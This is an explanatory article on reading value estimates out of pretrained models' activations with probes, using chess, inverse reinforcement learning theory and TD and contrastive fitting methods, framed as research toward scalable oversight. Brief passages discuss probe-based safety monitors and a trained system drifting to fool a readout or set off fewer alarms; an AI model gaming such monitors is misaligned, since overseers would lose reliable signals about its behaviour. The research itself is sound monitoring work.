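# Reading predicted values out of pretrained models for AI oversight

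## Predictive models, value functions and readouts

A value readout is a small model that uses the internal computations of a larger neural network to estimate how well things are going for some agent. The larger network may have learned only to predict what chess players, Go players or writers do next. AI safety researchers are interested in value readouts because a trustworthy one could help people supervise systems whose behaviour is too complicated for them to judge.

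Chess is the simplest case. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million human games, each written as a string of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models were trained only to predict the next character and were not given the rules. The larger model still made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and it won 64% of its games against the lowest setting of Stockfish, a powerful chess engine.

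An overseer who can't play chess might want to use this network to tell which side is winning a game. The network outputs a list of likely next characters, which doesn't answer the question, though its internal numbers might. Karvonen used them to recover where the pieces stood and roughly how good the players were, but not who was ahead. Gillin (2026), in *ChessGPT*, got a little closer with a similar next-move predictor by recovering the material balance, the difference in worth between the two sides' remaining pieces. That is a crude guide to who is winning, since a player who is a queen up can be one move from being checkmated.

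### Policies and values

The terms for describing how well things are going come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the start of an online course, and Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* define these terms in the same way. A state is a situation, here a chess position. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward collected from a given point on, sometimes discounted so that later rewards count for less. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so in chess the return is the result of the game.

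Three kinds of value follow from this:

- The state value, V, is the return expected from a state if the agent follows a given policy.
- The action value, Q, is the return expected after taking a given action and then following the policy.
- The advantage is Q minus V, or how much better the action is than what one would expect in that state.

Suppose a club player can either trade queens or sacrifice a knight, and players like her trade 70% of the time. After the trade they win 40% of their games, draw 20% and lose 40%, so the action value of trading is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. After the sacrifice they win 75%, draw 10% and lose 15%, so the action value of sacrificing is 0.80. The state value is the average of these action values, weighted by how often players choose each move, so it is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.59. Subtracting the state value from each action value gives an advantage of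 −0.09 for trading and +0.21 for sacrificing.

Each of these numbers depends on who plays the rest of the game as well as on the position, so an overseer asking for one has to specify the player. A grandmaster who always finds the sacrifice and follows it up correctly would have a state value near 1 here. A beginner who would go wrong two moves later might do better to trade. An engine recommends the move that is best if perfect play follows, which a human may not manage. Narayanan and colleagues therefore built a chess assistant that recommended the move with the highest action value under human play, and intervened where that move's advantage was largest. In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, this improved the results of weak and middling players and did as well as the engine's advice for strong ones.

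Ignoring discounting, the value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the change between successive value estimates plus any reward received in between. If the estimates are right, the TD error averages zero, and a large negative error marks a moment when things went worse than expected.

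The same terms apply to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Reward is harder to define because most text has no final score, so researchers have to decide what counts as success, such as a correct answer to a maths problem.

### Predictors and value heads

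A behaviour predictor is a model trained to predict the next action or token of the agents in its data. When it gives too little probability to the move a person made in a game, training adjusts its weights to give that move more, whether or not the person went on to win.

Many game-playing networks have a second output, a value head, which their designers train explicitly to predict outcomes. Leela Zero, the open-source Go program that *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines, is typical. Its policy head produces 362 numbers, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Its value head produces a single number, where +1 means the player to move should win and −1 means the opponent should, and training pushes this number towards the actual result. Leela Zero learned from games against itself, but Narayanan and colleagues trained the same pair of outputs on human games, so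 their value head estimates how a game will go when humans play it out.

Even a value head's output can be hard to interpret. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, includes a position that Stockfish rates as a forced win but the network gives a 1.4% chance of winning. After the one winning capture, the network's estimate jumps to 99.8%. The value head may have misjudged the position, but a low state value and a very high action value are also consistent with each other if the player would almost never find the capture.

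A pure behaviour predictor has no value output, so any value estimate inside it is a by-product of training. There is some reason to expect such an estimate, because people play differently when they are losing than when they are winning, and estimating who is ahead therefore helps predict their moves. An expert Go player, commenting on the Leela Zero article, describes a network trained only to predict human moves that developed an internal feature resembling predicted territory, which decides a game of Go. This suggests that behaviour predictors can learn something like value, though behaviour leaves much about value undetermined. Researchers can also compute a score, called an implicit reward, from the predictor's output probabilities without examining its internals.

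### Reading activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. In Karvonen's models each layer passes on 512 of them for every character. A readout, which most papers call a probe, is a small model trained to predict some quantity from another model's activations. A linear readout can only take a weighted sum, with at most a simple squashing function on top to turn the result into a probability:

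score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b

Here the h's are the activations, and the researcher fits the w's and b. To answer the overseer's question, the researcher would run the unchanged network on several thousand games it has never seen and save the activations from one layer at, say, move 30. They would label each saved set with the result of the game (1, 0.5 or 0), choose the weights that minimize the squared difference between score and label, and then test the readout on games not used in the fitting. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses the same squared-error fit to predict how often a language model will succeed at a task, from activations taken before it starts to answer.

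The labels determine which value the readout estimates. Predicting the average human result minimises squared error on human results, so this readout would approximate the state value under human play. Using Stockfish's evaluations as labels would instead give an estimate of value under nearly perfect play from the same activations.

Fitting a readout takes little compute. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running readouts inside live language models, describes fitting a detector of toxic comments in about four minutes on a laptop, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.85. AUC is the chance that a readout scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a readout that gave every lost game position a 0.6 chance of winning and every won position a 0.7 chance would have an AUC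 of 1, even though its probabilities were badly wrong.

A readout's test accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. Karvonen fitted a linear readout to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, and it was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of readout on a network with random, untrained weights was right 69.3% of the time, so a large part of the score did not depend on what the network had learned. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) also reviews the concern that a flexible readout can memorise its training labels, which is one reason researchers tend to prefer linear ones.

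Belinkov's main complaint is that a successful readout shows that a network contains information, but the network may not use it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives a clear example from networks that play noughts and crosses. Readouts separated illegal boards from legal ones with an AUC of 1.00 at every layer, yet the networks played exactly the same way on both.

The usual way to test whether a model uses a representation is steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes. Karvonen did this with a direction for player skill. In games that began with 20 random moves, the larger model won 16.7% of the time against Stockfish's lowest setting, and 43.2% with the high-skill direction added. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a comparable result for value itself in the language model Qwen3-8B.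 Pushing activations one way along a value direction makes the model abandon its line of reasoning less often, and pushing them the other way makes it do so more often.

Steering results show that a direction has an effect, but not that its label is accurate. For example, when Karvonen deleted a single pawn from the model's internal representation of the board, the other pawns also became less distinct.

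If the network's predictions don't depend on the value an overseer reads out, training didn't optimize for keeping that value accurate. The reading may then be wrong on other inputs even if it is right on the test set, so whether the network uses the value matters to an overseer who relies on the reading beyond the test set.

### A reward or a warning

One proposal is to use a readout as the reward for training another system. For example, a new chess player could learn by earning points whenever the readout's estimate of its position rises. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes using readouts to reward a language model for factually correct claims. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* instead uses a readout to predict the reward that a model's answer should earn, and training compares the actual reward with this prediction. The actual reward still comes from checking the answer, so a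 poor readout makes learning noisier without changing what the model is rewarded for.

The other use is to monitor the model and warn a human. In chess, the overseer would get an alert when the estimated value drops sharply after a move that looked harmless. Readouts of other properties are already used in similar ways. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned a diagnostic technique into active safety monitors. Part of their appeal is that they take less compute than having a second language model read all the text, because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. *Undercurrent*'s software can stop a model partway through an answer.

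Both uses are most appealing when people can't judge the behaviour themselves. Training AI systems on human preferences usually relies on people rating what the systems do, and Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that those ratings become less reliable as the systems become more capable. The problem of supervising a system that exceeds human abilities is known as scalable oversight. A value readout might help because it needs labels only for cases where someone knows the outcome, and it can then score cases where nobody does. But the overseer then relies on those scores when there is nothing to check them against.

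### What a trustworthy readout needs

Trusting a readout in that position requires five things, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The value is present. A network may predict moves well from patterns and habits without computing anything that amounts to who is winning, in which case no method will find it.

2. The readout extracts it accurately. It may have latched on to something that merely goes along with value, as material does in chess. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* raises the same concern about language models: a readout of preferences may really be detecting maths problems, which the model happens to prefer. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues ran into a version of this with agents that play the video game Pong. When they searched an agent's policy network for value without using labels, they found which side the ball was on.

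3. It is the right agent's value. Chess has two players with opposite interests, and a readout that confuses them is wrong in the worst possible way. A text can involve a writer, several characters and a reader, all of whom want different things.

4. It holds on new cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a readout was fitted on and those it is used on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested readouts that detect harmful requests and found that an alarm threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the readouts flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless requests that merely sounded harmful. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns values or policies from a fixed record of past behaviour, has a related problem with actions that the record rarely contains.

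5. It survives being optimised against. A system that earns reward from a readout will drift towards whatever raises the score, and fooling the readout raises it just as well as doing better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) takes on this problem for harmfulness and dishonesty, in one version with 16 non-linear readouts at a single layer, any of which can flag a token. A monitor faces less of this pressure than a reward does, at least until someone starts training the monitored system to set off fewer alarms.

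## What an agent's behaviour reveals about its values

Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward from its choices, has largely established how much records of agents' behaviour could reveal about value, even to a perfect learner with unlimited data. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they arrived at the same formula linking choices to values.

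### The soft-optimal policy

The formula needs an assumption about how agents choose. If an agent always took the action with the highest action value, its choices would reveal only that nothing else was better. Even a reward that was the same everywhere would explain them, since every action would then be equally good. Real agents vary their choices, though, and the variation carries information. The usual model therefore gives the agent a bonus for spreading its choices out. In each state s it picks the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

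Σₐ π(a|s) × [Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)]

where log is the natural logarithm. The second term, summed over the actions, is λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is. The positive number λ sets how much randomness is worth to the agent. Researchers call such an agent soft-optimal or entropy-regularised.

To find the probabilities, consider moving a sliver of probability from one action to another. Adding probability to action a changes the sum at the rate Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) − λ. At the maximum this rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise the agent would gain by moving more probability. So Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) is also the same for every action. The sum being maximised is an average of this quantity, so it equals the same number, and the maximised sum is the state value V(s). Rearranging gives

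log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ

Since the probabilities add up to 1, V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Both Q and V include the randomness bonuses the agent expects to collect later, so they differ a little from plain expected returns.

Economists get the same formula without the bonus. They assume that the agent always takes the action it most prefers, and that its preferences include small, passing whims that an observer can't see. Rawat and Rust show that if the whims follow a particular distribution, the agent's choices look random to the observer in exactly the way the formula describes, and λ measures the size of the whims.

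Now compare two actions in the same state. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / λ

and V(s) has dropped out. If an agent takes a 80% of the time and b 20% of the time, then a is better by λ log 4, or about 1.39λ. Adding 100 to both action values would leave the probabilities where they were. A chess player who splits 80 to 20 between two moves may be choosing between two ways to win or two ways to lose.

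### Any value function fits

V(s) also matters one step earlier, because an agent that expects to do well in s should be keen to get there. Perhaps an observer could read the value of a state off the agent's efforts to reach it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this doesn't work. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, any discount factor γ below 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Their Theorem 1 states that exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal with v as its value function:

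r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. The action value is the reward plus γ E[v(s′)], which equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the formula for V gives back v(s), and substituting both values into the formula for the policy gives back π. The rest of the proof shows that v is the only value function for this reward.

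Suppose λ is 1, the discount is 0.9, and an agent in state s goes to state A with probability 0.8 and to state B with probability 0.2. The table shows the rewards the theorem gives for three choices of v.

| v(s), v(A), v(B) | Reward for going to A | Reward for going to B | Q(s,A) | Q(s,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 4.78 | −5.61 | 4.78 | 3.39 |
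| 5, 0, −10 | 4.78 | 12.39 | 4.78 | 3.39 |

In every row Q(s,A) exceeds Q(s,B) by 1.39, so the policy is the same. In the first row, A and B are equally good places to be. In the second, B is far better, but the immediate reward for going there is so low that the agent usually chooses A. In the third, B is a terrible place, but the agent sometimes goes there because the immediate reward is large. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell these agents apart.

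Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities must sum to 1. That leaves n × k − n × (k − 1) = n free numbers, which are the values v(s), one for each state. More data won't determine these values, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) contains the same result and states that it holds however rich the data are.

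The first row is the hardest case for finding value inside a behaviour predictor. When v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s), so a perfect predictor's log-probabilities are a reward that fully explains the behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) both prove this result. An agent with that reward has no reason to plan, because every state is worth the same to it. Mathematically, a network could therefore predict the agent perfectly without representing any state as better than any other.

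### What behaviour does settle

Two rewards fit the same policy equally well if they differ only by γh(s′) − h(s) for each step from state s to state s′, where h is any function of the state. The γh(s′) added at one step cancels with the h(s′) subtracted at the next, once that is discounted, so the agent's total reward changes by −h of its starting state whatever it does. Researchers call this potential-based shaping, and for soft-optimal agents it accounts for all of the ambiguity about which reward fits the policy.

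Shaping changes a state's value by the same amount for every policy, so it preserves comparisons between policies that start from the same state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* includes a theorem to this effect. A soft-optimal chess player's choices could therefore show whether a knight sacrifice is better than a queen trade in a given position, but not whether that position is better than the one ten moves earlier.

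Behaviour can reveal enough about an agent's rewards for some purposes, even when many different rewards fit it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent rank policies in the same order, provided the dynamics and the discount stay the same. Training a new system on any of these rewards in the same environment would therefore target the right behaviour. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps. With 360 million parameters and 110 million recorded trips, it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A route planner compares routes between the same two places, so the values that behaviour leaves undetermined for the places in between largely cancel.

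A monitor needs more, because it has to notice when things are getting worse over time. Rearranging the formula in Theorem 1 gives

r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s) = λ log π(a|s)

for every choice of v. The left side is the TD error that one should expect after action a, so all that behaviour reveals about it is how improbable the action was. An alarm built on this would go off at unusual moves, good and bad alike, and a behaviour predictor's output already shows which moves those are.

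The ambiguity also matters when circumstances change. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. After any change in the dynamics, two rewards that fitted the original behaviour equally well can be at distance 1. The same is true after a change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. These are worst cases, and a sensible method may well pick a reward that carries over to the new circumstances. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a reward is sure to carry over only if it is correct up to a constant.

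### What removes the ambiguity

One remedy is to observe the same agent at different levels of patience. If A and B in the table are final states that pay out their whole value at once, and the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the first agent still goes to B 20% of the time. The second agent goes there only about one time in 220, because B's payout of 10 now counts for 5 instead of 9. The third agent goes there 93% of the time, because B's penalty now counts for less.

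In general, the two sets of choices give two formulas for the same reward. Subtracting one from the other removes the reward and leaves linear equations in the two value functions. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is determined up to a constant if the discounts or dynamics differ in a way that makes the solution to these equations unique up to constants. The choices can come from two different agents if both have the same reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into a test on the rank of a matrix and extended it to any number of experts.

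Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of experts is enough when part of the state, such as the weather, changes depending only on its own past. A farmer may love sunshine for its own sake, but she can't affect the weather, so her love of sunshine never shows in her choices. A good estimate of how her life is going should still rise when the sun comes out.

In a game, the opponent's replies are part of the dynamics, so a player who adapts to different opponents provides some of the variety the theorem requires. But *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) gives a condition under which the exact reward cannot be recovered from a single pair of policies. Its method aims only to recover a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses.

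Recorded outcomes are a more direct remedy. If a second data set records the rewards that people with the same policy received in each state, averaging those rewards gives the missing number for each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests historical patient outcomes as a source of such numbers in medicine. In chess, game results can provide them. A readout fitted to game results gets its reward from the labels, so Theorem 1 does not rule it out.

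A researcher can also make assumptions about the reward. Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in every state, such as doing nothing. In chess, that action could be resigning, which is worth exactly 0. Setting Q to 0 in the policy formula gives V(s) = −λ log π(resign|s), so a soft-optimal player who would resign 1% of the time is in a position worth 4.6λ. Accepting a draw is worth 0.5. If the same player would accept one 20% of the time, combining the two equations gives λ = 0.17 and V(s) = 0.77. But real players also resign out of courtesy and play on out of stubbornness. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly.

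Another common assumption is that the reward depends on the state alone. In the example, the rewards for going to A and to B would then have to be equal, which requires v(A) to exceed v(B) by log 4 / 0.9, or 1.54. Under this assumption, behaviour does reveal which state is better. Two states are linked if there is a state from which the agent could reach either in one step. Cao and colleagues show that when actions have deterministic effects and chains of links connect all the states, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant under this assumption. The assumption is also partly testable, because it produces more equations than unknowns and many policies fit no reward of this kind.

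The rules of chess supply both the dynamics and the reward, so nobody has to infer what the players want. One could estimate V for a position by having a behaviour predictor play both sides from there a few thousand times and counting the wins. When the reward is known, behaviour can even be used to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that assumed servers want to win the game and used the direction of their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as having even simpler dynamics than chess, since each new token is added to the end of the text. One can sample continuations as easily as chess games, but there is no given rule for scoring them.

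### Agents that make mistakes

We have assumed so far that the agent is soft-optimal, but people aren't. The club players in the earlier chess example traded queens 70% of the time, although they scored better when they sacrificed the knight. From that rate, the soft-optimal formula gives the trade an advantage of λ log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85λ. The trade actually scored 0.30 worse, so no positive λ gives the right sign. The error won't show up as a poor fit, because every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward.

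Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from how competent it is. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Any reward then fits any behaviour, since there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

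Most of the paper argues that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out these absurd planners. If simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, then some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. A champion who wants to win and plays very well is therefore about as simple to describe as one who wants to lose but consistently fails to. Watching more tournaments needn't help to tell them apart, because both would keep winning.

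Some parts of this argument are weaker than others. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer only qualitative support for their conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the absurd ones. But the sign reversal doesn't depend on that conjecture. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about rational behaviour that don't come from observation. Labelling a checkmate as good for the player who delivers it relies on such an assumption, though an uncontroversial one.

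In practice, researchers usually keep a definite model of behaviour and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate worked out how close it has to be. If a method assumes a soft-optimal agent, the reward it infers is guaranteed to rank policies correctly only if the agent really is soft-optimal. The guarantee holds even if λ is wrong, but not if the discount or the dynamics are wrong. A related model, in which an action's probability depends on its value under perfect play afterwards, tolerates more error. If the aim is only to recover the best policy, that model works for any agent that tries every action and takes the best ones most often. The club players don't meet even this condition. Still, a missing guarantee doesn't mean that large errors are typical. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of behaviour led to smaller errors in the reward.

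### Why a predictor might compute value anyway

These theorems limit what an observer can deduce from behaviour. But training keeps whatever internal computations improve a network's predictions, so the network could learn to estimate value without deducing it.

Chess has far too many positions for a network to memorise how people play in each. If players choose moves partly by judging the positions they lead to, a network that makes similar judgements can predict moves in games it has never seen. It might only compare the available moves and never represent who is ahead. But a single evaluation for all positions may well be easier to learn than a separate scale for each. Real players also play differently when they are losing, which the soft-optimal formula leaves out.

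Long records strengthen the case because an early advantage in a game shapes many later moves, and a network that detects it can use it to predict those moves. Some records also include the result, and a network trained to predict the result is learning to estimate value directly, as are models trained on records that contain returns.

The weakness of this argument is that simpler calculations also improve predictions. Counting material, recognising common openings and estimating the players' skill may deliver most of the improvement, and training does not reward a more accurate estimate of who is winning unless it improves predictions further. Training may also push the estimate towards the wrong quantity. A player's next move depends on what the player thinks of the position, so if most players overrate an attack, a network will predict their moves better by representing their inflated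 opinion than by representing how such games usually end. It could represent both, and then a researcher would have to tell them apart.

Because value helps predict behaviour, it is worth searching a network's activations for it, and the search is more likely to succeed where agents act on their judgement of the situation. The researcher still needs known outcomes to fit the readout, because value's usefulness for prediction doesn't determine the readout's scale or sign. Behaviour determines value only under extra assumptions, such as a known reward. Under those assumptions, any perfect predictor would contain enough information to work out the value of every state, and known outcomes would be unnecessary. Without those assumptions, two networks could make identical predictions in every position while only one of them represented who was winning. High accuracy at predicting moves is therefore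 no evidence that a value readout is correct, and the readout has to be checked against outcomes.

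## Methods for extracting a value estimate from activations

The most direct way to build a value readout is to fit it to known outcomes, such as the results of recorded games. If v(sₜ) is the readout's estimate at step t and Gₜ is the return from that step on, the researcher chooses the weights that minimise

Σₜ (v(sₜ) − Gₜ)²

added up over all the games. The result is an estimate of V for the players' own policy.

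The same procedure works on a language model's answers to maths problems, with a return of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier readouts, taken before a model began to answer, that predicted whether it would succeed. These were more accurate than chance on trivia but did worse on maths, so the paper's own experiments also take readings while the model is reasoning.

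Outcomes are noisy labels. A position that a player wins 60% of the time is labeled 1 or 0 in any one game (ignoring draws), and the average of 100 games has a standard error of 0.05. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) notes that averaging returns is unbiased, but the high variance can make learning slow. Saving more positions from each game helps less than one might expect, because they all share one result. A thousand games of 40 moves a side give 80,000 positions but only a thousand results.

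A readout trained by regression can also score well without tracking how the chance of success changes along the way. Suppose half of the maths problems are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 10% right. A readout that detected only difficulty would have an AUC of 0.90 at every step of the answer, but its estimate would never change, so it couldn't show that the model had just made a mistake. In chess, the gap in skill between the two players could have the same effect.

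### Fitting each estimate to the next one

TD training fits each estimate to the one that follows it, and only the last estimate to the result. It needs the same recordings, kept in order. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, applied it to answers that earn a reward r of 1 or 0 at the end. For an answer with n steps they minimise

(r − v(sₙ))² + Σₜ (γ v(sₜ) − v(sₜ₋₁))²

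where t runs from 1 to n. This is the sum of the squared TD errors, and the readout is again an estimate of V. Theirs was a small two-layer network, not a linear readout, and they used it to locate what they call value neurons.

Xu and colleagues prefer this loss because regression on the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question, such as its difficulty. Regression gives every step of an answer the same label, so difficulty improves the fit throughout, including at the start, where there is little else to predict from. TD training requires only the last estimate to match the result. By then the answer is almost complete, and its text usually separates right from wrong better than the question's difficulty does. Once the last estimate differs between good and bad answers to the same question, the target for the previous estimate differs too, and the difference spreads step by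 step to earlier estimates.

The discouragement is fairly weak, though. If the model gets a question right half of the time and the readout gives 0.5 throughout, then with no discounting every TD error except the last is zero. Regression would penalise the same readout at every step. With enough data, a readout trained by regression would also learn to follow the answer, since that reduces its error.

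Some evidence suggests that learned value estimates settle on this kind of fixed feature. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains one network to act and, alongside it, a second network called a critic to estimate values. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a small language model and trained only its critic, on recorded answers to maths problems. They calculated reference values for about 5,000 partial answers to roughly 1,000 problems by having the model finish each partial answer 20 times and averaging the rewards. They then compared the critic with a crude baseline, the model's average reward on the whole question, which is the same at every step.

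The baseline's average error was 0.164. On problems the critic had not trained on, its average error was 0.161 when its targets were final outcomes and 0.169 when the targets mixed in later estimates, as TD training does. Part of each error is noise in the reference values, since an average of 20 results can have a standard error as high as 0.11. But the critic's estimates also lay very close to the question's average. These critics were whole language models rather than readouts, so the results don't directly test Xu and colleagues' argument, but they do suggest that TD targets don't solve the problem.

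The activations apparently contained more information about value than the critics learned to use. Chen and colleagues also estimated the value of a partial answer by averaging the rewards of other attempts, giving more weight to attempts with similar activations. This method required no training and beat the question's average reward in every subject they tested.

TD training also goes wrong if the researcher adjusts both estimates in each TD error, because the true values then don't minimise the loss. Take an even game that one blunder decides, with a single position between the blunder and the result. The true values are 0.5 before the blunder and 1 or 0 after it, so the squared TD errors add up to 0.25. A readout that moved only to 0.75 or 0.25 after the blunder would have two errors of 0.25 each, and their squares add up to 0.125. The loss is therefore lower for a readout that underreacts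 to blunders, which are what a monitor most needs to catch. The usual remedy, which Chen and colleagues use to train their critics, is to treat the later estimate as a fixed target and adjust only the earlier one. Even then, TD training can become unstable when the recordings come from a policy other than the one being evaluated.

### Subtracting averages

A simpler method needs only two groups of situations, one better and one worse. The researcher averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, with one number for each activation, which serves as the weights of a linear readout. This method doesn't minimise a loss, and its score has no natural scale. The score can rank one position above another, but it can't give a probability of winning, such as 0.6, unless the researcher then fits a conversion to outcomes. The value direction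 in Qwen3-8B came from a comparison of this kind.

The method assumes that the two groups differ in value and, on average, in nothing else. Suppose one activation tracks who is ahead and averages 1 in won positions and −1 in lost ones. A second tracks how long the game has lasted, and it averages 0.5 and −0.5 because the wins in this collection happen to be longer. Subtracting the averages gives the direction (2, 1), which puts a third of its weight on the length of the game. Regression would give the second activation no weight if it didn't improve on predictions made from the first alone.

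Regression with 512 weights can fit 200 examples perfectly by chance, while averages of 200 examples are fairly stable. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's is therefore attractive when labels are scarce, provided the groups are well matched. Pairing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the question's difficulty from the comparison, and in chess one can match positions by opening, move number and player ratings.

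### Searching without labels

All of these methods need someone to say which outcomes or situations are good. Contrast-Consistent Search is an attempt to do without that. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed it to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and saved the activations for both versions. They subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the readout couldn't simply detect the last word. Then they fitted a linear readout that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the average of

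(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, a readout could make the first term zero by outputting 0.5 for every input.

Across five language models and ten data sets, the readout was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a readout fitted with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, a prefix full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the outputs from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the readout's accuracy. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means true, so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever assignment did better, which requires a few labels.

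Value has a similar symmetry in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss. If a situation s is worth v(s) to one player, it should be worth −v(s) to the other. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues used this idea to build a readout for the video game Pong in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*. They trained agents with PPO, first against themselves and then against a mixture of their current and earlier versions. They mostly studied their most capable agent with separate networks for choosing actions and estimating value.

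They had two agents play each other and recorded the game from both sides at every step. If s is the game as one player sees it and s′ is the same moment as the opponent sees it, they minimised

(v(s) + v(s′))² + α[(1 − |v(s)|)² + (1 − |v(s′)|)²]

with v between −1 and 1. The first term requires the two values to cancel. The second, with an adjustable weight α, stops the readout from giving 0 everywhere. For comparison, they also fitted supervised readouts at each layer, using the value head's outputs as labels.

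The unsupervised readout found something like value in the late layers of the value network, with some versions of the second term. In that network's early layers and in the policy network, it found which side the ball was on or approaching. Changing α didn't help much. Only the supervised readouts recovered value from the policy network. Dumas and colleagues judged these results from visualisations and acknowledge that they did not quantify how well the readouts matched the true discounted returns or the agent's own estimates. They also did not thoroughly test a step to remove the ball's position, similar to Burns and colleagues' normalisation.

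The failure is unsurprising given the loss function. A readout that gives +1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own side has a loss of exactly zero. But the agent's value head gave nearly even values until the ball had passed a paddle. A readout that accurately reported these balanced positions as 0 for both players would incur a penalty of 2α at each step from the second term. The loss is also the same if every sign is reversed, so it can't distinguish winning from losing.

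Requiring the values to cancel doesn't rule out many other quantities either. In chess, the difference in material, remaining clock time or the players' ages would cancel just as well. Hänni, who worked on the Pong experiment, had conceded in an earlier theoretical framework for such searches that the relations utilities should satisfy also hold for the expected value of any other random quantity. The method is also harder to apply to chess text. Each Pong player has its own view of the screen, but swapping the colours in a written chess game would give a record in which Black moves first.

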